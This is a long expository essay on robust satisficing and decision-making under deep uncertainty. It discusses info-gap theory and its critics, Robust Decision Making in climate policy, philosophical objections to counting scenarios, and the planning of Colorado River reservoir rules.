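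Another of the 2005 examples does offer such protection. A force has to push a vibrating system as far as possible by a set time, with limited effort. With Ben-Haim's figures, the computed best force moves it 1.25 units. The designer suspects that the model has an error of known pattern but unknown size. A force shaped so that this error cancels out would move the system only 0.78 units, however large the error was. The second force is safer if 0.5 units are enough, but if the task requires 1 unit, only the first leaves any margin for error.

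The recommendation therefore depends heavily on the requirement. Raising the acceptable loss from 3.4 to 3.6 switches it from A to B. Some requirements are set by physical facts, such as a beam's breaking stress, but others, such as a satisfactory profit, are partly a matter of choice. The method also ignores how far a result is inside the limit. If errors never exceed 0.5, both options always keep the loss to 6 or less, and B has the larger loss whenever the error is below 0.25. An analyst who chose B for its robustness would accept that larger loss to guard against errors that never occur.

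Ben-Haim contrasts info-gap analysis with min-max, which minimizes the worst loss over a fixed range of errors. If errors of up to 0.5 are possible, A could lose 6 and B only 4, so min-max selects B. Someone who must keep the loss to 3.2 would still choose A under info-gap analysis, because A meets that limit over a wider range of errors. They would accept a worse outcome if the error turned out to be large. Ben-Haim argues that min-max requires the analyst to know the largest possible error, which is often what people know least reliably. Info-gap analysis requires only that the decision-maker state what they need.

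### Robust satisficing as a norm

Simon recommended satisficing because people can't process enough information to find the best option. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue in *What Makes a Good Decision?* that robust satisficing is often the right standard even for someone with unlimited powers of calculation, because the missing information isn't available to anybody.

Schwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a student choosing among colleges. The textbook method is to score each college on its biology teaching, social life, location and so on, weight the scores by importance and add them up. But the scores are guesses, and so are the weights, since a seventeen-year-old's interests may change. Some things that will matter a lot, such as getting on with a roommate, are impossible to predict. They call this radical uncertainty and argue that any probabilities the student attached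 to these things would be made up.

They advise the student to decide what would count as a satisfactory education, then choose the college that would provide it under the widest range of circumstances. If Brown has three field biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose more and still be acceptable. Similarly, a saver who needs a million dollars for retirement should look for the investments that reach that sum under the widest range of conditions, instead of those with the highest expected return.

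Their argument is most persuasive when the leading options have nearly equal estimated value. Excellent colleges may score almost the same on the student's spreadsheet but differ greatly in how good they would be if something went wrong. Choosing the more robust one then gives up little estimated value, just as Pannell's farmers could depart from the computed rate of lime with little loss.

Schwartz and colleagues say that comparing colleges this way involves no judgement of probability. But counting departures treats those from one college as comparable to those from the other. If Swarthmore's biologist is sure to stay and all three of Brown's are looking for other jobs, Brown's larger margin means much less than it appears to. To correct for this, the student has to judge, at least roughly, how likely the departures are.

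### An experiment on quick decisions

Schwartz and colleagues doubt that many people consciously switch to robust satisficing when uncertainty is extreme, but people might still behave as if they did. Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes (2010), in *Robust versus optimal strategies for two-alternative forced choice tasks*, tested this idea on data from 80 people who had made long series of quick choices for money. Twenty judged the direction of a moving pattern, and sixty judged whether stars filled more than half of 100 positions on a screen.

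Each block of trials lasted a fixed time. A delay of half a second to two seconds followed each answer, and in some blocks the delay was longer after mistakes. Answering slowly reduced the number of mistakes but also the number of trials. In the standard model of such tasks, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then answers. The threshold that earns the most depends on how clear the signal is and how long the delays are. When delays are long, each extra moment of thought takes up a smaller share of the total time, so the best threshold is higher.

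The top 30 per cent of earners came close to the best balance between speed and accuracy. The others generally took too long. If they had misjudged the delays at random, some should have been too fast and others too slow, but no result in the lowest-earning tenth was too fast.

Zacksenhouse and colleagues considered two ways people might guard against misjudging the delays. Under maximin, a person assumes the delays could be longer than they seem by up to some percentage, and maximizes the worst rate of earning within that range. Under robust satisficing, the person sets a required rate of earning and chooses the threshold that achieves it over the widest range of delays. Both lead to slower answers than the optimum, and each has one parameter to fit per group of people.

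Maximin fitted the data best. The data were about 14 times as likely under maximin as under robust satisficing, and about 43 times as likely as under a rule that rewards accuracy for its own sake. Simply maximizing earnings fitted far worse than any of these. The comparison covered only the blocks without an extra delay for mistakes.

This is weak evidence that people reason by maximin. The maximin curve is the optimal curve with every decision time multiplied by the same factor, so anything else that slowed people down by a constant factor would fit equally well. The fitted factor implies that the lowest earners allowed for delays almost seven times as long as they seemed, which is hard to believe when the delays were two seconds or less. People also had little to gain from finding the exact optimum. In one typical condition, a threshold 25 per cent too high or too low reduces earnings by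 only about 1.3 per cent.

The experiment also gave people no target score, since every correct answer added to their earnings. Zacksenhouse and colleagues suggest that robust satisficing might fit better if people received a fixed reward for exceeding a set score. Even then, the result would show how people decide, not whether they should decide that way.

### When robustness raises the chance of success

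The case for robust satisficing is much stronger if the more robust option is also more likely to succeed. Ben-Haim proves several theorems on when this holds in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* In the simplest, the loss depends on one unknown number and either only rises or only falls as that number increases. The theorem also assumes that the choice of action doesn't affect the number's probability distribution or the sets of possible errors.

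One of the examples is an animal with an hour left to feed. Its present site yields 1 unit of energy an hour. Another site yields an estimated 1.1, but this estimate is unreliable. The animal can move after 0.1 hours, for an expected total of 1.09, or after 0.4 hours, for an expected total of 1.06. To survive, it needs the new site to yield at least:

| Energy needed to survive | If it moves after 0.1 hours | If it moves after 0.4 hours |
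|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 1.03 | 1.033 | 1.05 |

If the animal needs 0.9, moving later succeeds whenever moving early does, and sometimes when moving early fails. Moving later is therefore at least as likely to succeed under any probability distribution and is also more robust, although its expected total is lower. If the animal needs 1.03, moving early is better on both counts.

An error in the estimate of 1.1 does not change this ranking, provided that the estimate is high enough for both plans to meet the requirement. But comparing the yields in the table gives the same ranking without constructing any nested sets.

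Many problems don't meet these conditions. An investor's choice of portfolio, for example, changes how uncertain the return is. Ben-Haim shows that robustness then matches the probability of success only if the sets of possible errors reflect how the true distribution changes with the choice. Suppose option C has a predicted loss of 2 and D a predicted loss of 1, but the analyst believes that D's errors are four times as large as C's. If the loss must not exceed 5, C's robustness is 3 and D's is 1. If D's errors are really no larger than C's, an analyst who chooses C for its greater robustness has chosen the option less likely to succeed.

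Ben-Haim suggests that competition could favour decision-makers who happen to use suitable sets, since they would survive more often. That might explain the behaviour of animals or firms that face the same kind of problem repeatedly. It doesn't help someone making a single decision, who can't check the sets against an unknown distribution.

The theorem for a single unknown also excludes the tracking loss, which rises whether θ is too high or too low. In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim explains that when a result has to stay between two limits, robustness is usually a poor guide to the probability of success, because moving away from one limit brings the other closer. Suppose the sharp loss has a tolerance of 2 and the true value is equally likely to be anywhere from the estimate to 4 units above it. Acting on the estimate has a robustness of 2 and succeeds half the time, while aiming 2 units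 higher has a robustness of zero and always succeeds. A manager whose estimates tend to err in one direction, as fish stock assessments may, could face this problem. Ben-Haim advises policymakers to decide which direction of error matters more and guard against that one.

### The dispute with Sniedovich

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich began a campaign at the end of 2006 to stop the spread of info-gap analysis in Australia, where its users included conservation biologists. He objects in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* that the method isn't new and can't cope with the severe uncertainty for which Ben-Haim recommends it.

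On the first point, Sniedovich proves that info-gap analysis is a case of maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. In the equivalent game, a player chooses an action and an error size h, and an opponent then picks the most harmful value within that range. The player receives h if the action still meets the requirement and nothing if it doesn't. With a requirement of 6, the best move in the earlier example is option B with h = 1.5, because the player would receive nothing with any larger h. The highest guaranteed payoff in this game always equals the highest robustness.

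Ben-Haim argued in 1999 that info-gap analysis can't be a worst-case analysis, because its sets of possible errors have no limit and a larger error could always do more damage. Sniedovich replied that the relevant worst case is failure to meet the requirement, which a larger error can't make worse. Ben-Haim later accepted that an observer can describe any robust-satisficing choice as a min-max choice by picking a suitable range of errors, and vice versa. He maintained that the two methods still differ for the person deciding, who may know the requirement but not the range.

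Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and the proof undermines Ben-Haim's claim that the theory is radically different from all others. Sniedovich adds that engineers already called the quantity the stability radius, which is how far a system can move from its nominal state in the worst direction before it becomes unstable. But Ben-Haim is right that the method can give a different recommendation from ordinary min-max on losses, as it did with options A and B. The equivalence requires a payoff that depends on the error tolerated instead of the size of the loss.

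The second objection matters more in practice. Info-gap analysis searches outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so an option's performance further away doesn't affect its measured robustness. Suppose option X meets the requirement for errors up to 1 and fails for all larger ones, while option Y fails only for errors between 0.5 and 0.6. X has twice the robustness of Y. If the estimate is little better than a guess and errors of up to 100 are possible, Y is almost certainly the better choice. Sniedovich compares the method to searching for treasure around central Melbourne because of a rumour, when the treasure could be anywhere in Australia.

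Ben-Haim replies that robustness measures how wrong an analyst can be and still get an acceptable result, not how wrong the analyst actually is. Sniedovich responds that it only measures the size of a safe region around a chosen point, which one could calculate for any point, even a bad estimate. Ben-Haim partly concedes this in his 2005 chapter. In an example about a failing spring, he acknowledges that whether a given robustness is large or small depends on a judgement of how wrong the estimate could be. The user therefore needs some knowledge of the likely errors.

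Unlike robust optimization, info-gap analysis doesn't require the user to state a range that contains the true value, so the user can apply it without checking how good the estimate is.

Sniedovich's objection matters little in problems like the animal's, where if one yield at the new site is low enough to cause failure, every lower yield is too. The search therefore can't miss a safe region at lower yields. When several uncertainties interact, or the loss rises and falls as a single uncertain quantity changes, an option may fail close to the estimate and succeed almost everywhere else. An analyst with a weak estimate then also has to test the options at values far from it.

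## Climate policy chosen by satisficing across scenarios

Robust Decision Making (RDM) tests policies across the whole range of scenarios that analysts consider plausible, whereas info-gap analysis searches outwards from one estimate. Analysts simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of scenarios, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and try to find a policy that does reasonably well in almost all scenarios. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed RDM around 2000 for deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities of its inputs. Its uses now range from climate policy to river planning.

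Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, used an early form of the method to ask whether governments should subsidize low-emission energy as well as tax carbon. In standard economic theory, a tax that charges polluters for the damage they do is the most efficient way to cut emissions, unless markets fail in some other way. A subsidy can be worth its cost if early buyers of a new technology help later ones, by lowering its price or showing how well it works. In 2000 nobody knew how large those benefits would be, and forecasts could not settle the disagreement about them.

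### A carbon tax, a subsidy or both

Robalino and Lempert's model follows many producers, each choosing among high-emission energy (such as coal), medium-emission energy (such as natural gas) and low-emission energy (such as renewables or new nuclear plants). Producers differ in how they trade cost against performance and in how much they dislike risk. They can't be sure how well a new technology will suit them, so they ask others who have used it. The cost of a technology falls as producers adopt it:

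cost = first cost × (units adopted so far)^(−β).

Every doubling of adoption cuts the cost by about 7 per cent when β = 0.1, and by 34 per cent when β = 0.6, the top of the range for low-emission technology.

The carbon tax starts at $100 per ton and rises by 5 per cent a year, but it drops back to $100 if the world economy shrinks. The subsidy starts at 40 per cent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends permanently once the technology has half the market, or after 15 years if the technology has less than 20 per cent. The third policy combines the two. Robalino and Lempert chose the best tax and the best subsidy for the average value of each parameter, so the candidates were optimal policies for a central model. Preliminary checks suggested this choice made little difference to the results.

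The model has more than 40 parameters, many of them very uncertain. Robalino and Lempert searched for combinations of parameter values that passed three tests, instead of assigning probabilities to them. The model had to reproduce 1995 market shares, it had to reproduce emissions and energy use at the time, and no technology could grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the market in less than 20 years. The search produced 1,611 combinations, all consistent with the available data, but their projections of yearly emissions during the century ranged from about 1 billion to over 30 billion tons of carbon.

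Comparing the policies across every dimension of uncertainty would have taken too long and produced results that were impossible to interpret. Robalino and Lempert therefore used a regression to find which parameters most affected the future market share of low-emission technology. They then ran the policies on a grid of values for four of these parameters and for the damage from climate change, holding the other parameters at their averages. At each point they calculated each policy's regret relative to the best of the three, measured by the present value of world output from 1995 to 2045. Because the comparison covers only these three policies, one with zero regret may still be far from the true optimum.

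The tax alone did best in what Robalino and Lempert call the classical limit, where producers have similar preferences, learn little from one another and do little to bring down costs. When differences in preferences, learning and cost reductions were larger, the combined policy did best. The subsidy alone was never a viable response.

Differences among producers favour the combined policy because they create a group already inclined to try the new technology. The subsidy goes only to producers willing to adopt it, whereas a tax raises costs for everyone. The combined policy was also better when producers' risk aversion was low or high, but the tax alone was better in between. If producers hardly mind risk, the subsidy cheaply speeds up a change that would have happened anyway. If they mind it a great deal, a few bad early experiences could stall the technology for years, and the subsidy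 helps to get it started.

Fairly small benefits from early adoption were enough to justify the subsidy if producers were varied and averse to risk. In that case, a β of about 0.1, a sixth of one estimate for natural gas turbines, was sufficient.

Robalino and Lempert then varied the probabilities of a classical economy and of low climate damage to find which beliefs would favor each policy, judged by expected output. The combined policy had the higher expected output if the probability that the benefits to others were important was at least about one third. This threshold implies that the combined policy gains about twice as much when those benefits are important as it loses when they aren't.

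Finally, a computer searched about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for counterexamples. Apart from the cases already known, the tax alone did better only if producers learned nothing from one another, if they learned little and had identical preferences, or if energy costs had no effect on economic growth. At some other points, the results varied too much from run to run to show which policy was better.

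The search covers parameter error much better than structural error, because every scenario uses the same equations. Robalino and Lempert acknowledge that producers in the model question others at random, which is almost certainly a poor picture of how real firms learn. They could compare β with data on actual technologies, but had no data for the learning parameters. Their study supports some subsidy, but doesn't show how large it should be.

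### Carbon budgets that keep losses tolerable

Robalino and Lempert ranked policies by regret and expected output but did not set a standard for what counts as good enough. Later work on carbon budgets, which limit total carbon dioxide emissions over some period, does set one. Drouet et al. (2015), in *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment*, used evidence from a report by the United Nations climate panel to estimate how likely different economic losses are under each budget. They distinguished uncertainty about what will happen if a given model is right from uncertainty about which model is right.

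Researchers later used six of these models to compare nine budgets for the years 2010 to 2100. The models combine two estimates of the cost of cutting emissions with three assumptions about how steeply damage rises with temperature. The smallest budget, 1,000 billion tonnes, would require ending fossil fuel use very rapidly, and the largest, 5,000 billion, would require no special effort. The loss is the percentage by which consumption per person in 2100 falls short of what it would be with neither climate damage nor climate policy.

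The standard has two parts, a maximum loss and a minimum probability of staying within it. Suppose a budget must have at least a 90 per cent chance of keeping the loss within 10 per cent. One model gives it a 95 per cent chance and another gives it 80 per cent. If w is the weight on the first model, the combined probability is 80 + 15w per cent, which reaches 90 when w is two thirds. The budget therefore meets the standard for one third of the possible weightings, and this share is its score. With six models the calculation is the same in principle, but it requires finding the volume of a region in several dimensions.

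The scores for three of the budgets under two different standards are:

| Carbon budget (billion tonnes) | Loss of at most 10%, with probability at least 90% | Loss of at most 1%, with probability at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | just over 20% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 7% | 0% |

Budgets between 2,000 and 3,000 billion tonnes did best under most standards, because they guard against both expensive emission cuts and severe climate damage. The smallest budget did best only when the researchers required a very small loss and accepted a very low chance of achieving it. The recommendation therefore depends on the requirement, as it does in info-gap analysis.

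The result did not depend on satisficing. Choosing the budget with the lowest expected loss under the most pessimistic of the six models selects 2,000 billion tonnes, and budgets of 2,500 and 3,000 have only slightly higher losses. By this measure, the loss is fairly flat near its minimum, so an error of a few hundred billion tonnes in the middle of the range would matter little.

The researchers presented the numbers to demonstrate the method and warned against drawing firm conclusions about policy. The analysis covers only the year 2100, although two paths with the same total emissions can carry different risks before then. Modelling tipping points, such as melting permafrost, more explicitly might also lead to a smaller budget.

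### What satisficing means here

Satisficing can mean several different things, as the sale of a house illustrates. A seller who follows Simon's rule sets a price, say $300,000, and accepts the first offer that reaches it, which saves further searching. The philosopher Michael Slote defended the more contentious idea that a seller who already has offers of $300,000 and $320,000 may rationally accept the lower one because it is good enough, even though taking the higher one would require no extra effort. A seller who follows robust satisficing compares the buyers by how much could go wrong with each sale before it brought in less than $300,000.

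Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, argue that Simon's reason for satisficing does not justify robust satisficing. Simon's rule is for deciding when to stop searching, but an analyst using robust satisficing already knows all the available policies. Robust satisficing doesn't need Slote's claim either. If two policies are acceptable in equally many scenarios, the analyst can still reject one that is worse than the other. The method even maximizes the range of scenarios in which the result is acceptable.

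*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* asks whether methods like RDM define what a correct decision is or are procedures for reaching one. If they are procedures, they need a record of success to support them, and Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has one for policies whose effects will take decades or centuries to appear. Studies of RDM have instead examined how people use its tools and what they think of them. RDM's developers often present it as a way to frame a decision, but they have also recommended robustness and satisficing as standards for choosing. Mogensen and Thorstad examine that recommendation as a principle and raise two challenges to it.

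### Whether counting scenarios brings back probabilities

The case for robustness begins with the risk that a policy that is optimal under a best-guess probability distribution will be disastrous under others that the evidence does not rule out. But considering only the worst of these distributions ignores how a policy performs in all the moderate cases. Mogensen and Thorstad find it natural to prefer a policy that does well under more of the plausible distributions.

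But "more" requires a way to measure the size of a set of distributions. Someone who counts scenarios equally is in effect assigning them equal probabilities, which deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. If an acceptable result is worth 1 and an unacceptable one 0, the policy with the most acceptable scenarios is the one with the highest expected value under those probabilities.

The count also depends on how the analyst divides the possibilities. Robalino and Lempert used six levels for how classical the economy is, and only one of them was fully classical. Counting the levels equally would give that case a weight of one sixth, or one eleventh if there were eleven levels. They avoided the problem by leaving the weight unspecified and reporting the weights at which the preferred policy changes.

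Weighting whole models causes the same difficulty. In the two-model carbon budget example, the budget met the standard for a third of the possible weightings. Suppose another team publishes a slight variation on the more pessimistic model, with nearly the same 80 per cent chance. The first model still needs about two thirds of the weight, but only about a ninth of the weightings now give it that much. The budget's score falls from 33 to 11 per cent, although the evidence has hardly changed.

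*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists as one strength of RDM that it needs no input probabilities, and as one criticism that analysts select "plausible" scenarios by rules of thumb. These points are connected because, once an analyst counts scenarios, selecting them has much the same effect as choosing probabilities.

The statistician Leonard Savage objected that assigning probabilities to several probability distributions, to limit the harm from relying on a wrong one, still commits one to a single distribution for the outcomes. If the chance of severe climate damage is either 20 or 60 per cent, and each figure is equally likely to be right, the overall chance is 40 per cent.

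Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer. Some philosophers hold that when the evidence is vague, the most reasonable state of belief is vague too, and that it is represented by a set of distributions, none of which is the correct one. A weight of one third on part of the set then describes the size of that part, not the probability that it contains the correct distribution, so the collapse does not follow.

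Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that this answer fits RDM as its users describe it. RDM's users often say that the true probabilities are unknown, which implies that one of the distributions is correct. The answer also fails when analysts count scenarios directly, as they commonly do, because exactly one possible state of the world is the real one. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the objection harder to escape in that case. Without any weights, an analyst can still report which conditions favour each policy, but cannot say that one policy succeeds in "more" of them.

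### Starr's rule and the split vote

Even if one accepts counting, what to count is not obvious. In the 1960s Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is optimal under the largest share of possible probability distributions. This is robust optimizing, and it doesn't require deciding what result is good enough. Lempert has cited Starr's rule as an inspiration for RDM, which makes RDM's move from optimal to acceptable results harder to explain.

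Mogensen and Thorstad compare Starr's rule with robust satisficing by treating each distribution as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite, as in most public elections. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every option that is good enough, and the option with the most approvals wins.

Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a combination of tax and subsidy, and 40 per cent prefer the tax alone. The combination wins. If it is replaced by two versions, one with a slightly more generous subsidy, and its supporters divide evenly between them, each version gets 30 per cent. Under Starr's rule the tax then wins with 40 per cent, although no voter likes it more than before. With approval voting, supporters of one version would presumably approve of the other too, so each would still have 60 per cent. The tax would win only if more than a third of those supporters also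 found it acceptable, and its win would then be justified.

This weakness is serious for policy analysis because almost any policy has many nearly identical versions. Starr's rule could reject a good type of policy because the analyst had described it in more detail.

Approval voting avoids the problem only if the standard stays the same when the list of options changes. RDM usually defines an acceptable result as one with low regret, and regret depends on the other options. Suppose a result is acceptable when its loss is within 2 of the lowest in that scenario, and the losses in five scenarios are:

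| Policy | Scenarios 1 and 2 | Scenarios 3 and 4 | Scenario 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 20 |

If only A and B are available, A is acceptable in four scenarios and B in three. Adding C lowers the best loss to 5 in scenarios 1 and 2, so A is now acceptable in only two scenarios. C is also acceptable in two, so B ranks first with three. Adding C has therefore reversed the ranking of A and B, even though C does not rank first itself. With a fixed limit of 12 on the loss, A ranks first with or without C.

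Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard. They add that some outcomes are catastrophic whatever the alternatives were. A runaway greenhouse effect that ended life on Earth would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Regret also has an advantage in very bad scenarios. If every policy there exceeds a fixed limit of 50, the count doesn't change when a policy reduces the loss from 100 to 60. Regret reflects the improvement, but it also lets irrelevant options affect the ranking.

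The comparison with voting supports robust satisficing over Starr's rule, but Mogensen and Thorstad concede that some other voting method might be better than both, and that many such methods need no threshold. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying satisficing.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would give each model a probability, use those probabilities to average the losses, and choose the policy with the lowest average, instead of using either count. Analysts can do this even when there are no agreed frequencies. Broome (2012), in *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change*, notes that the axioms behind expected utility theory do not require objective probabilities. Broome's advice elsewhere, as Mogensen and Thorstad quote it, is to "do your best with probabilities and values."

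Heal and Millner (2015) explain that this approach gets its authority largely from a theorem by Savage, which shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain attractive axioms must act as if they had a single probability distribution. They question whether rationality requires a single distribution for the consequences of climate policy.

Savage's theorem shows that a consistent person has some set of probabilities, but not that those probabilities are well founded. Someone who is almost certain that climate damage will be small can satisfy every axiom. The worry about relying on best guesses therefore remains, though averaging over several models reduces it because the policy no longer depends entirely on one model.

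Averaging also has the advantage of accounting for the size of a loss, whereas a count of acceptable scenarios treats a loss just above the limit the same as one a hundred times larger. The two approaches can still be used together. For example, a Bayesian can see from Robalino and Lempert's map that the exact probability of important benefits to others doesn't matter as long as it is clearly above or below one third.

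### Satisficing with a sharp loss

A small example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Let the loss be 10(a − θ)², and suppose θ is either 0 or 3. The losses from several actions are:

| Action | Loss if θ = 0 | Loss if θ = 3 | Acceptable scenarios, limit of 10 | Acceptable scenarios, limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 160 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
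| 1.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 90 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the highest acceptable loss is 25, robust satisficing works well. Only actions between about 1.42 and 1.58 are acceptable in both scenarios, and the midpoint is one of them. The midpoint also has the smallest worst-case loss and is the best action for a Bayesian who considers the scenarios equally likely.

With a limit of 10, an action is acceptable only if it is within 1 unit of θ, so no action is acceptable in both scenarios. Counting acceptable scenarios then ranks −1 above the midpoint, because −1 is acceptable in one scenario and the midpoint in none. But −1 loses 160 if θ is 3, about seven times the 22.5 that the midpoint loses in either scenario. If q is the probability that θ is 3, the average loss from −1 is 10 + 150q, so −1 is better on average only if q is below one twelfth.

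Mogensen and Thorstad's proposal to reject inferior options removes −1, since an action of 1 loses the same if θ is 0 and much less if θ is 3. But the count still ranks 0 and 3 above the midpoint, although either could lose 90. When no action can succeed in both scenarios, the rule selects one that succeeds in a single scenario, regardless of how much it loses in the other.

Counting probability distributions instead of scenarios helps a little. The average loss from action a is 10a² + (90 − 60a)q. An action of −1 keeps this within the limit of 10 only if q is zero, so it no longer scores well. Actions of about 0.38 and 2.62 score highest, and each is acceptable for about 13 per cent of the possible values of q. An action of 0.38 could still lose 69, but it ranks above the midpoint because the midpoint's average loss exceeds 10 for every q.

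Starr's rule cannot rank the actions between 0 and 3 here. The optimal action for any q is 3q, so each of these actions is optimal for exactly one of the infinitely many values of q.

For a loss of c(a − θ)² and two scenarios a distance D apart, the midpoint has a loss of cD²/4 in both. No action is acceptable in both unless the limit is at least this high. With c = 10 and scenarios at θ = 0 and θ = 3, the limit must be at least 22.5. With a much flatter loss, c = 0.1, a limit of 0.225 would be enough, and a limit of 10 would make any action from −7 to 10 acceptable in both. Levin and Williams found the same pattern in their monetary models.

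Satisficing across scenarios is easiest when losses are flat, which is also when model errors do the least harm. When the loss is sharp and the scenarios are far apart, there may be no policy that meets the standard in every scenario, and choosing the one that meets it in the most scenarios can be reckless. In that case, an analyst should compare the sizes of the losses before choosing.

The count is appropriate if all failures are equally bad. For example, if any loss above 10 destroyed a dam, the dam would be lost in both scenarios under the midpoint but in only one under −1. For most losses from climate policy, however, the size of the failure matters. A society that loses 11 per cent of its consumption is far better off than one that loses 40 per cent, even if both have missed a target of 10.

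A policy that can change sometimes meets a standard that no fixed policy can. Suppose the loss accrues every year for ten years, and the true value of θ becomes known after the first year. Starting at the midpoint gives a loss of 22.5 in that year and none afterwards, so the average in either scenario is 2.25 a year, well within the limit of 10. Starting at −1 could give a loss of 160 in the first year, an average of 16. RDM usually looks for adaptive policies, and Robalino and Lempert's subsidy is one, since it ends when the technology has clearly succeeded or failed. The advantage depends on learning soon enough and on being able to change course cheaply, which is harder for power stations that last for decades than for a tax rate.

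## Operating rules for the Colorado River

The rules that govern the Colorado River's main reservoirs expire at the end of 2026. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the largest dams, compared possible replacements by counting the futures in which each gave an acceptable result. The river supplies about 40 million people, and the law still divides its water according to an overestimate of its flow.

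### The flow assumed in 1922

Water managers measure the river in acre-feet. One acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot, and three million acre-feet (maf) would serve more than 25 million people for a year. In the Colorado River Compact of 1922, seven states divided the river between an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). Each basin received 7.5 maf a year. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, these shares were based on an estimated average flow of about 18 maf from 1906 to 1921. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 maf a year, bringing the total to 16.5 maf.

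The later averages in the table come from the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026). They measure natural flow, the amount of water that would pass Lees Ferry in Arizona if nobody stored or used any upstream. The last column leaves out evaporation and the tributaries below Lees Ferry.

| Years | Average flow (maf a year) | Flow minus the 16.5 maf promised |
|---|---|---|
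| 1906–1921 | about 18 | 1.5 |
| 1906–2024 | 14.6 | −1.9 |
| 1988–2024 | 13.0 | −3.5 |
| 2000–2024 | 12.4 | −4.1 |

The negotiators had a short record from a wet period. The river's flow averaged 18 million acre-feet (maf) a year over the first 16 years and about 14.1 maf over the next 103. More data corrected that error, but the river has since changed. Since the late 1980s, the same rain and snow have produced less flow because of higher temperatures, so even the average since 1906 is now too high as an estimate of current flow.

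Tree rings extend the record because trees grow less in dry years. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Resources* (2026) cites a reconstruction back to the year 762, in which no period of the same length was as dry as 2000 to 2024. Tree rings also show a severe drought from 1576 to 1600. Planners with only the measurements since 1906 would have underestimated how long a drought can last.

The shares are fixed volumes, like a fishing quota set in tonnes, so they do not shrink with the supply. If everyone took their full share at the flows of 2000 to 2024, the shortfall in the table would drain the two largest reservoirs from full to empty in about 13 years. Actual use is lower, averaging 13.1 maf in 2020 to 2024 according to the Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026).

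The states negotiated the Compact's division of the river rather than minimizing a loss function, so there is no displacement to measure. A better estimate of the flow might have led to smaller shares, a different split or no agreement. The case can therefore show how fixed allocations perform when the supply is overestimated, but not how much an optimizer would have lost from the same error. It also shows how satisficing across scenarios works when a government has to use it.

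### The 2007 guidelines

Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, stores water at the lower end of the Upper Basin. Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam, supplies the Lower Basin. The 2007 guidelines set how much water Powell releases to Mead and when the Lower Basin must accept less than its normal 7.5 million acre-feet a year.

For its main test of these rules, Reclamation replayed the measured flows since 1906. Each simulation began in a different year of the record and returned to 1906 after the last year. This keeps wet and dry years in a realistic order, but no simulation can contain a drought worse than the worst on record, except where the end of the record meets the beginning. The average across all the simulations equals the historical average. By the figures above, flows from 1906 to 1999 averaged about 15.2 maf, nearly 3 maf more than the river has carried since. Reclamation also tried flows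 reconstructed from tree rings, but only as a sensitivity check.

Lake Mead's surface averaged 1,170 feet above sea level from 1939 to 2007 and about 1,087 feet from 2008 to 2024. In 2022, Reclamation declared the first shortage in the lake's history. By spring 2023, Lake Mead and Lake Powell together were 24 per cent full. In the summer of 2026, their combined storage was the lowest since May 1957, before Lake Powell existed, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026).

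The draft of the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) concludes that the 2007 guidelines were not robust enough, even with almost continuous emergency measures in recent years. Testing the guidelines on drier flows could have exposed this weakness in advance. But it might not have led to stricter rules, because the river's managers have relied on agreements among the states, and the states would have had to accept larger cuts.

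### Twelve hundred futures

Reclamation had tried for years to predict the effects of drought and climate change better, as Jenkins (2025), in *As Colorado River Negotiations Near a Critical Deadline*, recounts, before it turned to a different approach. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that scientists expect a drier river but do not agree on how much drier or on how likely each possibility is. For the draft environmental impact statement of January 2026, Reclamation therefore used a form of Robust Decision Making with 400 sequences of future flows:

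| Source of the flows | Sequences |
|---|---|
| Measured flows of 1988–2023, replayed from different starting years | 36 |
| Climate-model projections | 64 |
| A continued drying trend with large swings between years | 100 |
| Flows from the drought of 1576–1600, in random order | 50 |
| Older climate projections, with wet and dry years in patterns taken from tree rings | 150 |

An algorithm selected the last two groups from much larger collections. At each step it added the sequence least like those already chosen, to fill gaps in the range of conditions. Reclamation had first removed 996 very wet sequences from the older climate projections because it doubted that such high flows were realistic.

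Average flow ranges from about 8 to 20 maf across the 400 sequences. About half are drier than the 1988–2024 average, and just over a quarter are drier than the 2000–2024 average. Reclamation combined each sequence with three starting reservoir levels to produce 1,200 futures. It then simulated every alternative in each future, month by month, from 2027 to 2060.

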